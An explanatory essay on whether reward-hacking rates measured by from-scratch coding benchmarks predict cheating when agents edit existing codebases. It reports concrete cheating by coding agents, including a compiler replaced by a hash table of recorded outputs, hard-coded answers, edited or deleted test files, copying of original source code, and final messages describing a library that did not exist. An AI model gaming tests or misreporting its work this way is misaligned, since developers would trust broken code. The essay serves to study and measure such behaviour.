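# Do reward-hacking rates from from-scratch coding benchmarks hold for edits to existing codebases?

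## What a cheating rate is and what it would mean for one to transfer

A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes and runs code over many steps, using tools such as a terminal. Developers usually judge its work by running automated tests, but agents sometimes pass the tests without doing what the developer asked for. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating, and several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) measure how often it happens. In some of the best-known benchmarks, the agent writes an entire program from scratch, whereas much professional programming consists of small changes to existing software. For example, a team might want an agent to change 50 lines in a repository (the store of a project's files and their history) of several hundred thousand lines. If the only published cheating rate for that agent comes from from-scratch programs, the team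 needs to know how well it predicts how often the agent will cheat on edits like theirs.

That depends on what the rate counts, and on what the team hopes to predict with it.

### What counts as reward hacking

A test runs some part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected value. Developers collect tests into a suite and run the suite after each change. The suite is a proxy for what they want, a program that works for its users, because nobody can try every input. A coding agent's scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and feedback, often lets the agent run the tests, read the failures and try again. Tests that the agent can read or run while it works are called visible tests. Evaluators also use held-out tests, which the agent never sees, only to judge the finished work.

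Reward hacking means scoring well on a check without doing what the check is meant to verify. For example, a developer might ask an agent for a function that tells whether a number is prime, and supply three visible tests, which check that 7 and 13 are prime and 8 is not. The agent could write a function that answers yes to 7 and 13 and no to everything else. This function would pass all three tests but be wrong about every other prime. The agent could also edit the test file so that any answer passes, or have its program read the expected answers from that file.

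*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking by comparing two rewards. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that reaches a target. One file holds the puzzle and another holds the test, and the model can change both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test reports a pass, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. A run counts as reward hacking when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. The definition works cleanly here because the test checks exactly what the puzzle requires, so the two rewards can differ only if the model tampers with a file.

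In ordinary software, an honest bug can also make code pass the visible tests and fail held-out ones. An agent might write a real primality check that tries every divisor below the square root but forgets the square root itself. The function would pass the three tests but call 49 prime. Held-out tests would catch both this function and the fake one. Khalifa and colleagues say of their own later experiments on standard coding problems that passing the visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of hacking. To tell a bug from a hack, somebody has to read the code or the record of the agent's steps.

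An agent that fails tests because it misunderstood the request has not cheated. It builds something sensible that the developer did not have in mind, and often fails tests that depend on details it was never given. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task that asks for a diagram tool to take account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the request, so many valid solutions crash before any test of their behaviour runs. In another task, the description covers one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three.

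Bad tests can also lead agents to cheat. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) discusses contest problems that have several valid answers but tests that accept only one, sometimes an arbitrary one. An agent can hardly pass these tests without hard-coding the expected output or changing the tests. The paper also describes a grey area of "heuristic" solutions, such as a program that solves small inputs properly but returns a fixed guess for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned behaviour and keep it separate from reward hacking, though they concede that some would see it as a best effort. Another team could classify these solutions differently and get a different rate from the same code.

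### Writing from nothing and editing what exists

In a from-scratch task, the agent writes the whole program from a specification, starting with nothing or with empty stubs. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) has tasks at the short end of the range, which are self-contained problems from programming contests on three competition sites. The model reads a problem statement with a few example tests and writes a program. Evaluators then grade the program on tests the model has not seen, about 17 per problem on average. Jain and colleagues keep adding problems and record each one's release date, so evaluators can test a model only on problems published after its training data ends.

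An incremental edit is a change, such as a bug fix or a new feature, to a codebase that already exists and must keep working. The agent inherits a structure that other people chose. It usually also inherits regression tests, which check that the change hasn't broken behaviour that worked before; a program written from scratch has no earlier behaviour to break. The version history shows how developers fixed similar faults, and a public project's later history may contain the fix the agent is supposed to work out. Finding and copying that fix is called solution retrieval. The conventions of the surrounding code can settle points that the request leaves open. A colleague or user is normally waiting for the change, and they can answer questions and will notice if the feature does not work.

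The standard benchmarks for this kind of work belong to the SWE-bench family. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took 2,294 past issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, together with the changes that resolved them. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. To pass, its change must satisfy at least one test that failed before the human fix and passed afterwards, and it must not break the regression tests (a median of 51 per task). The codebases average 438,000 lines, and the human fixes average 32.8 changed lines in 1.7 files.

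SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers checked for clarity and fair tests. Its edits are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that fixes the engineers expected to take under 15 minutes change five lines on average. The team's 50-line change matches the average for fixes rated at one to four hours, which make up only 8% of the set. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) uses larger changes. Its 1,865 problems come from 41 repositories, some of them bought from startups and never public, and its reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified in February 2026, citing faulty tests and models that had seen the solutions in training, and recommended Pro instead. It then withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after finding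 many broken tasks in Pro too.

Even a flawless SWE-bench would reproduce only part of the team's situation. The original issues often grew out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, as OpenAI notes, but the benchmark agent gets a fixed text and cannot ask questions. Brand and Denain add that the selection favours clearly written issues with well-defined solutions, in open-source projects that the models probably know from training. A rate measured on LiveCodeBench would therefore have to transfer twice to apply to the team, first from contest problems to repository benchmarks and then from those benchmarks to the team's own code.

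### Quantities that all get called a rate

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, a benchmark of from-scratch programs, subtract one pass rate from another. Their reward hacking gap is

Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the finished program passes and s_test is the share of held-out tests it passes. Nobody has to decide whether the agent cheated, which makes the gap cheap and repeatable. The price is that it includes every honest bug the visible tests happen to miss. It also grows or shrinks with the difficulty of the held-out tests.

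A second approach is to count runs. A judge, which may be a person, another language model or a script that detects edits to the test files, decides whether the agent cheated in each run. The cheating rate is the share of runs that the judge flags, but researchers disagree about which runs to include in the denominator. Khalifa and colleagues include only solutions that pass the visible tests, because a model too weak to pass anything would otherwise look honest. Gabor and colleagues warn against that filter because it would miss an agent that hard-codes a few answers and still fails. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) addresses how to rank agents, which is discussed below, but a ranking also depends on the choice of denominator. Studies also differ in what they count as cheating. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long tasks, counts runs in which the agent attempts to exploit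 the environment or the tests.

The remaining quantity comes from tasks that no agent can pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters tests so that they contradict the request (a test might require the code to report that 7 is not prime) and uses the pass rate as the cheating rate.

An invented example shows how far these numbers can drift apart. Suppose one agent attempts 100 tasks, once each, with the following results.

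| Runs | What the agent did | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Wrote a correct program | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | Made an honest mistake that the visible tests miss | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | Stored the visible answers in a table | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | Hard-coded a few answers in an unfinished program | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | Tried honestly and did not finish | 50% | 50% |

The average pass rate is 92.5% on visible tests and 77.5% on held-out tests, a gap of 15 percentage points. Honest mistakes account for 10 of those points. A perfect judge would flag 8% of all runs, or 5.9% of the 85 programs that pass every visible test. The agent's behavior on impossible tasks can't be inferred from the table, and its pass rate on them could be 5% or 90%.

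The impossible-task figure is a conditional propensity: how often the agent cheats given a particular situation. Turning it into an overall cheating rate takes two more numbers. If a share *p* of a team's tasks contain a test that honest work cannot pass, then

overall rate = p × c₁ + (1 − p) × c₀

where c₁ is the cheating rate on those tasks and c₀ the rate on all the others. Impossible tasks supply c₁ alone. With p at 2% and c₁ at 50%, they would add one percentage point to the team's overall rate, and a headline figure of 50% would badly mislead anyone who took it for a forecast. The team would have to estimate p from its own repository.

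A measure of cheating that works in one setting may also be impossible to compute in another. According to OpenAI, the agent in SWE-bench does not see the tests that decide its grade. This means there is no visible pass rate for the requested change to compare with a held-out one. Where the gap between the two rates can be computed, it can miss solution retrieval. An agent that copies the published fix will normally pass both visible and held-out tests, so the gap is zero, but a judge who reads the run may well call it cheating. Comparing a from-scratch rate with a repository rate therefore requires first checking that both measure the same thing.

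### Level, ranking and factors

In social science, external validity is the extent to which a finding holds for other populations, settings and times. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies the idea to evaluations of generative AI. External validity can mean several things for a cheating rate.

The most demanding kind of transfer is transfer of level, where an agent that cheats in 10% of from-scratch runs also cheats in about 10% of edits. A team needs this to decide from the benchmark how many changes to check by hand. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study of ChatGPT conversations rather than coding agents, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measure whether each forecast gets the direction of change right (directional accuracy) and, separately, how close the predicted frequency comes to the real one (rate calibration). They regard calibration as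 the most ambitious measure of success.

A team choosing between two agents needs only their ranking to transfer, so that the agent that cheats less on the benchmark also cheats less on the team's code, whatever the actual percentages. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* calls this predictive validity and defines it as the correlation between a system's rank on the benchmark and its rank outside it. If every agent's cheating rate transferred exactly, the ranking would too, but the ranking can also hold when the rates change, for example if both agents' rates triple. Accuracy followed this pattern in one comparison in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), where the ten leading image classifiers all lost between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points on a new set of test images, but none moved more than one place in the ranking.

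Some factors raise or lower the rate, such as whether the agent can edit the tests or how strictly the instructions forbid shortcuts. For these, the question is whether a change that reduces cheating on a benchmark also reduces it in a real repository. Egami and Hartman's *Elements of External Validity* distinguishes between generalizing the size of an effect and generalizing only its sign, and notes that generalizing the size requires stronger assumptions. For example, a safeguard might halve cheating on contest problems but reduce it by a tenth on edits to a large codebase. Only the sign would have transferred, but the team would still have a reason to adopt the safeguard.

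## Benchmarks in which agents build programs from scratch

SpecBench, which Weco AI released in May 2026, has 30 tasks, each requiring an agent to build a complete piece of systems software. The smallest is a JSON parser, whose reference solution is about 1,500 lines of Python, and the largest is an operating-system kernel, whose reference solution is about 110,000 lines of C. The others include a spreadsheet engine, emulators for two game consoles, and several compilers and databases. The agent starts from empty stubs, so it has to design the program's structure as well as write the parts. Zhao and colleagues built the benchmark to find out how often programs pass their visible tests even though their structure is unsound.

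### The design of SpecBench

The agent gets a written specification, the stubs and visible tests that each check one feature. It writes code, runs the tests and revises for a fixed number of steps. The held-out tests combine the features. For example, one task is to build a database for SQL, the standard language for querying tables. Its visible tests check separately that the program can select rows, join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might require all four in a single query.

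Zhao and colleagues argue that a program that meets the specification must have a reward hacking gap (visible pass rate minus held-out pass rate) of zero. They say the held-out tests add no requirements because, according to the specification given to the agent, users will combine features as these tests do. Their reference solutions pass both the visible and held-out tests, so it is at least possible to pass both.

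The experiments used three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source tool OpenCode with models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. An outer program ran the agent repeatedly and chose which version of the code it should work on next. Under the simplest strategy, Linear, each step revises the previous version and the last version is the result. Autoresearch also works along a single chain but keeps whichever version had the best visible score. AIDE builds a tree of versions. At each step it picks the most promising one so far and has the agent redraft, debug or improve it. The experiments took about 2,000 runs and cost almost $39,000.

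### Scores on the two suites

Most combinations of agent and strategy had nearly perfect visible scores, but held-out scores were much lower and varied widely. No strategy was reliably the safest. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between visible and held-out scores under all three strategies. Codex got its best held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

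Weaker models had larger gaps between visible and held-out scores, though the strongest models still had a gap. When Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, visible scores hardly varied across the ranking, but held-out scores fell steeply as models got weaker.

A longer search did not reliably narrow the gap either. The researchers tracked the gap at every step, both for typical runs (the average of the middle half) and at the 90th percentile (a gap larger than in nine out of ten runs). Codex and Claude Code began with fairly small gaps that grew in the later steps, and the severe cases often got worse. The team's earlier study of agents that optimize existing code found a similar trend. The researchers suggest that an agent can keep adding fixes for individual failing tests without repairing the underlying design. AIDE and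 Autoresearch also favor versions with high visible scores, regardless of how those scores were achieved. A developer who asks an agent for one small change usually has no outer search loop, so this part of the effect may be weaker in everyday use.

If agents build only what the tests check, better visible tests should narrow the gap. Zhao and colleagues tried this by adding visible tests that combine features, first in simple combinations and then in ones about as hard as the held-out tests, while leaving the held-out suite unchanged. With combination tests visible, the SQL database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the C compiler's gap rose by 25 points, and the gap barely moved on several other tasks. The SQL task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points, so a 26-point drop in a single run would amount to about three tests.

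### How much program size explains

The abstract of the SpecBench paper reports that the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body of the paper gives about 27 points, and applies the figure to the 90th percentile of the gap. The figure therefore estimates how much worse the bad runs get as programs grow, but a reader of the abstract could easily take it for the growth of the average gap. Zhao and colleagues report that the average also rises with size, but they give no slope for it. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines.

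The fit has an R² of 0.21, meaning that program size accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the results. The kernel is about 73 times the size of the JSON parser, so a slope of 27 points per tenfold increase in size predicts a gap about 50 points larger for the kernel. With so much scatter, any particular task could land far from the prediction. Some small tasks have features that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide neatly into modules.

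Programming language also changed with size. Seven of the nine smallest tasks use Python, and none of the nine largest do. The visible test suites did not grow with the programs, as the following table shows. Its last column divides the average number of lines by the average number of visible tests.

| Size of reference solution | Tasks | Average lines | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Lines per visible test |
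|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 102 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 80 | 209 |
| About 25,000 lines and up | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 99 | 844 |

The largest programs have almost nine times as much code per visible test as the smallest. Zhao and colleagues give a related explanation for the trend, which is that the number of connections between parts of a program grows much faster than the number of tests of single features. If sparse testing is the cause, a large codebase with many tests for its size could have a small gap.

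The trend can't be used to predict results for a 50-line change to a repository of several hundred thousand lines. The smallest program in SpecBench is 30 times the size of that change, and the data don't show whether to apply the trend to the size of the change or the size of the repository. The paper leaves to future work whether the same failures appear in larger real-world repositories.

### Three programs with a gap

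The most blatant case comes from the C compiler task, in which each visible test supplies a small C program and its expected output. Codex compiled these programs with GCC, a standard compiler already installed on the machine, and recorded what they printed. It then wrote a 2,900-line table that pairs a hash (a short fingerprint) of each program's text with the recorded output. Its compiler hashes the source code it receives, looks up the output and emits machine instructions that print it, without translating the program. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

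Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. This version would have been far more useful to a user, but the search strategy, AIDE, selected Codex's lookup table as the final result because it scored higher on the visible tests.

The SQL database failed in a less obvious way. To list the departments with more than ten employees, for example, a database has to join the employee and department tables, group the rows by department name, count each group and discard the small ones. The agent had written a separate handler for each operation, and each worked by itself. But the handlers shared no record of which columns existed at each stage, so the grouping code could not find a column that the join had brought in. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, a gap of 65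 points. Zhao and colleagues call this failure feature isolation and found it much more often than memorization.

They also tested a compiler that no search loop had produced. Claude's C Compiler is a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. Its developers worked against the GCC torture suite, a collection of more than 900 C programs for testing compilers, and it passes the whole suite. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. AIDE agents had a median gap of 55 points on the same task. (Their gaps started at zero, but the zeros belonged to compilers that did not work at all: a program that fails everything has no gap.)

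Almost all of the 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs. A C compiler should reject code that defines the same variable twice or passes three arguments to a function that takes two, but this one accepted it. It passed more than 97% of the held-out tests that combine features in valid programs. The gap therefore depends heavily on the mix of held-out tests. Of the 299 held-out tests, 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid code, and without them the gap would be close to zero. Another 150 come from the torture suite, which the developers had been using all along. If those are left out instead, the pass rate on the remaining tests falls to about 66% and the gap rises to about 31 points.

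### Hacking or lack of skill

Zhao and colleagues reason that a compliant program passes both suites, so a positive gap "reflects the agent gaming the proxy." If the held-out tests add no requirements, a positive gap shows that the program fails to meet the specification, but not that the agent gamed the tests, because honest bugs also add to the gap. For the C compiler, the held-out tests may in fact add requirements. Rejecting invalid code is part of the C language, but it is not a combination of the features that the visible tests cover, and Zhao and colleagues say that the failures to reject such code were not composition failures.

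They also write that deliberate exploits are rare and that the feature isolation in the SQL database "is not the agent deliberately reward hacking." They still count it as reward hacking because their definition, taken from reinforcement learning theory, compares a proxy reward with the true one regardless of intent. A practical reason for this usage is that isolated handlers will mislead a developer who sees only a clean test report just as badly as a lookup table would.

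The two problems need different remedies, though. A rule against hard-coding, or a monitor that reads the agent's work, might have prevented the memorizing compiler, but neither would help an agent that cannot design a query engine. A team deciding how far to trust an agent needs to know whether the agent hard-codes answers or lacks the ability to do the task.

A program written without shortcuts can still score much lower on held-out tests than on visible ones. Suppose each feature passes its own visible test but fails in 10% of the situations that arise when features are combined. If the failures are independent, a held-out test that needs four features passes with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which leaves a gap of about 34 points.

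Several of SpecBench's results suggest that the gaps reflect a lack of skill. Weaker models would have larger gaps even if every model tried equally hard. On several tasks, the gap did not change after the agent could see tests like the held-out ones, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that those combinations are probably difficult to implement. Claude's C Compiler also has a gap, although nobody optimized it against SpecBench's visible tests. In the SQL experiment, by contrast, the agent fixed most of what it had previously left broken once it could see combination tests, so it had been capable of better work.

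A small experiment at Microsoft separates the two explanations more clearly. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had GitHub's Copilot agent, using either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, rebuild an interactive data table for a different web framework. The agent had to deliver a reusable library that other applications could import. The researchers' 222 tests operate the table in a browser through a demonstration page that is supposed to use the library. The agent had no access to the tests in six runs. In the other twelve, it could run them and see each test's name and result but not its code.

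Without the tests, all six runs produced a real but unfinished library, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. With access to them, eleven of the twelve runs scored 221 or 222, and in the remaining run the agent never ran the suite. But in seven of those eleven, the agent had written some of the table's functions directly into the demonstration page, and the library's own version was missing or unused. To confirm this, Ma and colleagues replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing. All 29 column-resizing tests still passed in one GPT run, while 12 of the 29 failed in a Claude run whose page did use the library.

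The agent built a library whenever it had no tests to aim at, so lack of skill cannot easily explain why the library was missing when tests were available. Ma and colleagues nevertheless decline to call the behavior cheating, because the tests were correct and the agent made the tested functions work. They find signs of both poor integrity and poor competence. One GPT run planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe," which suggests a knowing shortcut. The closing messages of several runs described a complete library that did not exist, which suggests that the agent had not noticed it was missing. The study covers one task and 18 runs, so it shows that visible tests can have this effect but not how often they do. SpecBench's measure would probably also miss the problem, because held-out tests that went through the same demonstration page would pass.

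The size of a gap also depends on how the hidden tests relate to the visible ones. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave 14 recent models 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. The agents improve a starting solution, so these are not from-scratch tasks, but the comparison of scores resembles SpecBench's. On the 21 tasks where the researchers could score both visible and hidden cases, the finished work scored 18 points higher on the visible ones. Yet a review of all 2,912 runs found attempts to exploit the task or its grader in only 38 (1.3%). When asked to forecast their hidden scores, the models overestimated them by 21 points on average, as one would expect if they mostly believed that their work was sound.

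Cole and colleagues call the difference a deployment gap. It averaged about 11 points on tasks whose provided cases resemble the hidden ones, and about 24 points on tasks where the two differ by design. For two of the latter tasks, which require methods that work on new machines or in new regions, they say a gap is expected and does not indicate overfitting. SpecBench's suites also differ by design, since one tests single features and the other tests combinations, so some of its gap would remain even if no agent cheated. Gaps and cheating are still somewhat related. Gemini 4 Argon had by far the largest gap in OWE-Bench, at 35 points, and also the highest rate of exploit attempts, at 5.3%.

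Two later papers comment on SpecBench's measure, though neither reran the benchmark. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) notes that the gap records a difference in test outcomes, whereas other studies observe hard-coding or test tampering directly. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) objects that evaluations such as SpecBench do not distinguish an honest failure from a deliberate decision to stop. An agent that tells the developer that grouped joins do not work yet gets the same gap as one that declares the database finished, although the developer is much better off with the first. (An unrelated benchmark by Hamblin and colleagues, which Ma and colleagues cite, is also named SpecBench.)

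### Benchmarks that look for cheating directly

EvilGenie, which appeared in November 2025, tests directly for cheating. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and made cheating easy. The agent works for up to ten minutes in a folder that holds the problem, a solution file, test cases and the script that runs them, and it can edit all of these. The researchers randomly withhold 30% of each problem's test cases, up to a maximum of ten. To detect cheating, they run the withheld tests, automatically check the test files for changes, and have language models read the finished code. A person reviews whatever these methods flag.

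The table gives the results for the 145 problems with fair tests, as percentages of each agent's runs. Codex used GPT-5, Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Outcome | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
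| Altered the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted a test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Each agent explicitly cheated in only one to three runs. Gemini CLI deleted test files only after its solutions had passed, so Gabor and colleagues treat the deletions as unwanted tidying rather than reward hacking. Claude Code's reward-hacking rate rises from about 2% to about 23% if heuristic solutions count. The agents hard-coded answers far more often on the nine problems whose tests reject some valid answers or contain mistakes. Codex did so on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two.

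The withheld tests added little to what a language-model judge could find by reading the code. Across all the problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one withheld test, the pattern that SpecBench's gap measures. On review, seven of these were reward hacks, three were heuristic solutions and four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three heuristic solutions by Claude Code did not fit the pattern because they passed every test, and some of its hard-coded programs did not fit because they failed even the visible tests. GPT-5, acting as the judge, raised one false alarm on the fair problems and missed no known case. However, the comparison of judges contained only 12 true cases of misbehavior, and reviewers only spot-checked unflagged solutions. Gabor and colleagues expect judging to be harder in larger codebases with more complex goals.

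On EvilGenie's fair problems, between 0.7% and 4.2% of each agent's solutions passed the visible tests but failed a withheld one. These figures are shares of programs, so they are not directly comparable with SpecBench's gaps of more than 40 points. Part of the difference also comes from the tests. EvilGenie draws its withheld tests at random from the same pool as the visible ones, while SpecBench uses withheld tests designed to exercise what the visible tests leave out. SpecBench's programs are also much longer.

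*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, yields a different kind of from-scratch rate, based on judges' readings of the agents' runs. It gives the agent a compiled program and its documentation and has it write source code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs include the database SQLite and the video toolkit FFmpeg. The agent sees none of the tests, so there is no gap between visible and hidden test scores to compute. In the main experiments it has no internet access. The researchers also ran four models with access, still telling them not to cheat, and had nine language-model judges read each run for signs that the agent had looked up the original source code or merely wrapped the original program.

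By majority vote, the judges flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 36% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21%, Gemini 3 Flash on 20% and GPT-5 mini on 1%. Looking up source code accounted for 79% to 95% of the flagged runs, and held-out tests would not expose this kind of solution retrieval. The judges were much less reliable here than on EvilGenie's short problems, disagreeing with one another on 40% to 57% of tasks for the three models with high rates. Yang and colleagues concluded that evaluators should block internet access by default.

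Claude Opus 4.6 appears in both SpecBench and ProgramBench, although in different scaffolds. On SpecBench it has a gap of 43 to 48 points, most of which comes from features that do not work together. Its cheating rate on ProgramBench is 21%, and most of that cheating is copied code and depends on an internet connection. Although both figures describe the same model building programs from scratch, neither could be used to predict the other.

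## Why the rate could rise or fall when the agent edits existing code

An existing repository gives a coding agent a structure to work within and old tests that catch some of its mistakes, which could lower the cheating rate. It also gives the agent test files to edit and past fixes to copy, which could raise the rate. Both effects depend on the repository's tests leaving some room for cheating, which a result from reinforcement learning theory makes very likely.

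### When an agent can game a check

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. They call a proxy reward hackable if it ranks one policy above another and the true reward ranks the same two the other way round:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average proxy and true rewards that a policy earns. In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher on it while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. SpecBench's C compiler task contained a hackable pair too: the lookup table beat the real compiler on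 the visible tests and lost to it on the held-out ones.

The main theorem concerns agents that may choose actions at random, with any probabilities. For them, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof is short for policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Such a policy can be a mixture that plays the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. For any other policy, one value of λ gives the mixture the same proxy reward as that policy, and one gives it the same true reward. If these values differ, a mixture with λ halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, so the proxy is hackable. If they never differ, the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

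Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies can help. There is then always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided the policies' visit counts (how often each takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added that condition as a correction. But Skalse and colleagues show that the main theorem still applies when the restriction only rules out low-scoring policies, or very random ones.

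No realistic test suite ranks programs exactly as their users would, so agents can in principle game the tests in both existing repositories and from-scratch tasks. The theorems don't establish how often they will. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and consider their definition arguably too strict, since one misranked pair is enough to make a proxy hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under that definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if maximizing it leads to a worse true result than the reference policy achieves. For a software team, the reference policy could be its usual way of working.

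### Reasons to expect less cheating

Most of SpecBench's gap came from features that worked alone but failed together. A small edit adds few new parts, so it creates few new combinations to get wrong, and the gap should shrink. It may not shrink if the small edit has wide effects, as some do. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to one method of jsoup, a Java library for reading HTML. The method decides whether to print an element on a new line, and the change affected tests in three packages. Researchers could test whether smaller edits produce a smaller gap by having one agent make edits of different sizes in the same repository.

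Existing code also supplies abstractions that an agent would otherwise have to invent. SpecBench's SQL database failed because its handlers shared no record of the available columns. A mature database already has such a record, so an agent adding a feature only has to use it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides some support. It turned the histories of 140 Python projects into chains of 20 consecutive requests and ran hidden tests after each one. When agents worked on the developers' own code, between 93% and 97% of requests passed, depending on the model. Cheating that those tests would expose therefore affected at most about 7% of requests, and probably fewer, because honest mistakes also fail tests. However, the agents had no visible tests for the new behavior, so they had less opportunity to game tests than SpecBench's agents did.

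Regression tests should make crude shortcuts harder, since a hard-coded answer that passes a new test may make an old one fail. This works only if the old tests run the changed code. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured how often they do in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, using 1,877 merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project accepted) on which coding agents had worked. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java projects but only 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. A team can measure this coverage in its own repository. If it is low, regression tests are a weak reason to expect less reward hacking.

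A reviewer who knows the code can read a 50-line change in minutes, which nobody can do for a 30,000-line database. Review can lower the rate of cheating in accepted code without changing how often the agent cheats. The agent itself would cheat less only if it expected a review and acted on that expectation. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same tasks with and without notice that someone will read the result. Replacing the human reviewer with a model does not look promising. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, ten models judged finished implementations and were right 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted between 77% and 95% of the incorrect implementations. These models had no long experience with the project, though, so the result is weak evidence about how well an expert colleague would review.

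### Reasons to expect more cheating

In a workplace, the tests usually sit in the repository that the agent is editing, and many legitimate code changes require editing them. After the jsoup change, several tests still checked for the old line breaks, and a developer had to correct them. A team therefore can't simply forbid test edits, and an edit made to cheat can go unnoticed among the legitimate ones.

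*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against widespread tampering with existing tests. It compared 18,375 merged pull requests that involved agents with 95,759 that showed no trace of one, all from 391 Java repositories. Within the same repository and for changes of similar size, pull requests involving agents had 24% to 30% lower odds of modifying existing tests and 23% to 49% lower odds of deleting tests. However, reviewers may have removed bad edits before merging, and the study does not separate honest edits from dishonest ones. In a better study, judges would read every test edit, including those in rejected pull requests.

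Codebases also contain tests that contradict what a developer now wants. ImpossibleBench deliberately creates such contradictions, and Zhong and colleagues found that leading models frequently cheat when they encounter them, with stronger models generally cheating more than weaker ones. In a workplace, the agent can often update the outdated test and say so instead of cheating, so its cheating rate could be much lower than on ImpossibleBench.

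When an edit makes an existing test fail, it can be hard to tell whether the test is outdated or the edit is wrong. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) describes an agent that changed how the book catalogue OpenLibrary matches records. Three existing tests failed, and the agent considered whether they were outdated, but its change had broken support for records in an older form. If it had rewritten the tests, it would have hidden this fault, perhaps without realizing it. To count only tests that contradict the task, a team could use a rule from *SpecGuard* (2026), in which a model judge labels a test as conflicting only if the test requires behavior incompatible with what the issue intends. A test does not count just because it fails on the unrepaired code.

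Repositories have requirements that the request leaves out. In one case from *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent added an option to the template engine Jinja and passed all 171 functional checks, but omitted the changelog entry required by the project's contribution guide. In a more serious case from *SWE-Shift* (2026), an agent was working on the web framework Django when a collaborator added an interface to it. The agent used the interface, then removed it, and all 39 original tests still passed. Each task in *SWE-Gate* (2026) comes with a sample repair that passes the functional test but breaks a rule a reviewer would enforce. Held-out tests for such rules would widen the gap between visible and held-out scores, but a judge looking for cheating would first have to establish that the agent knew the rule.

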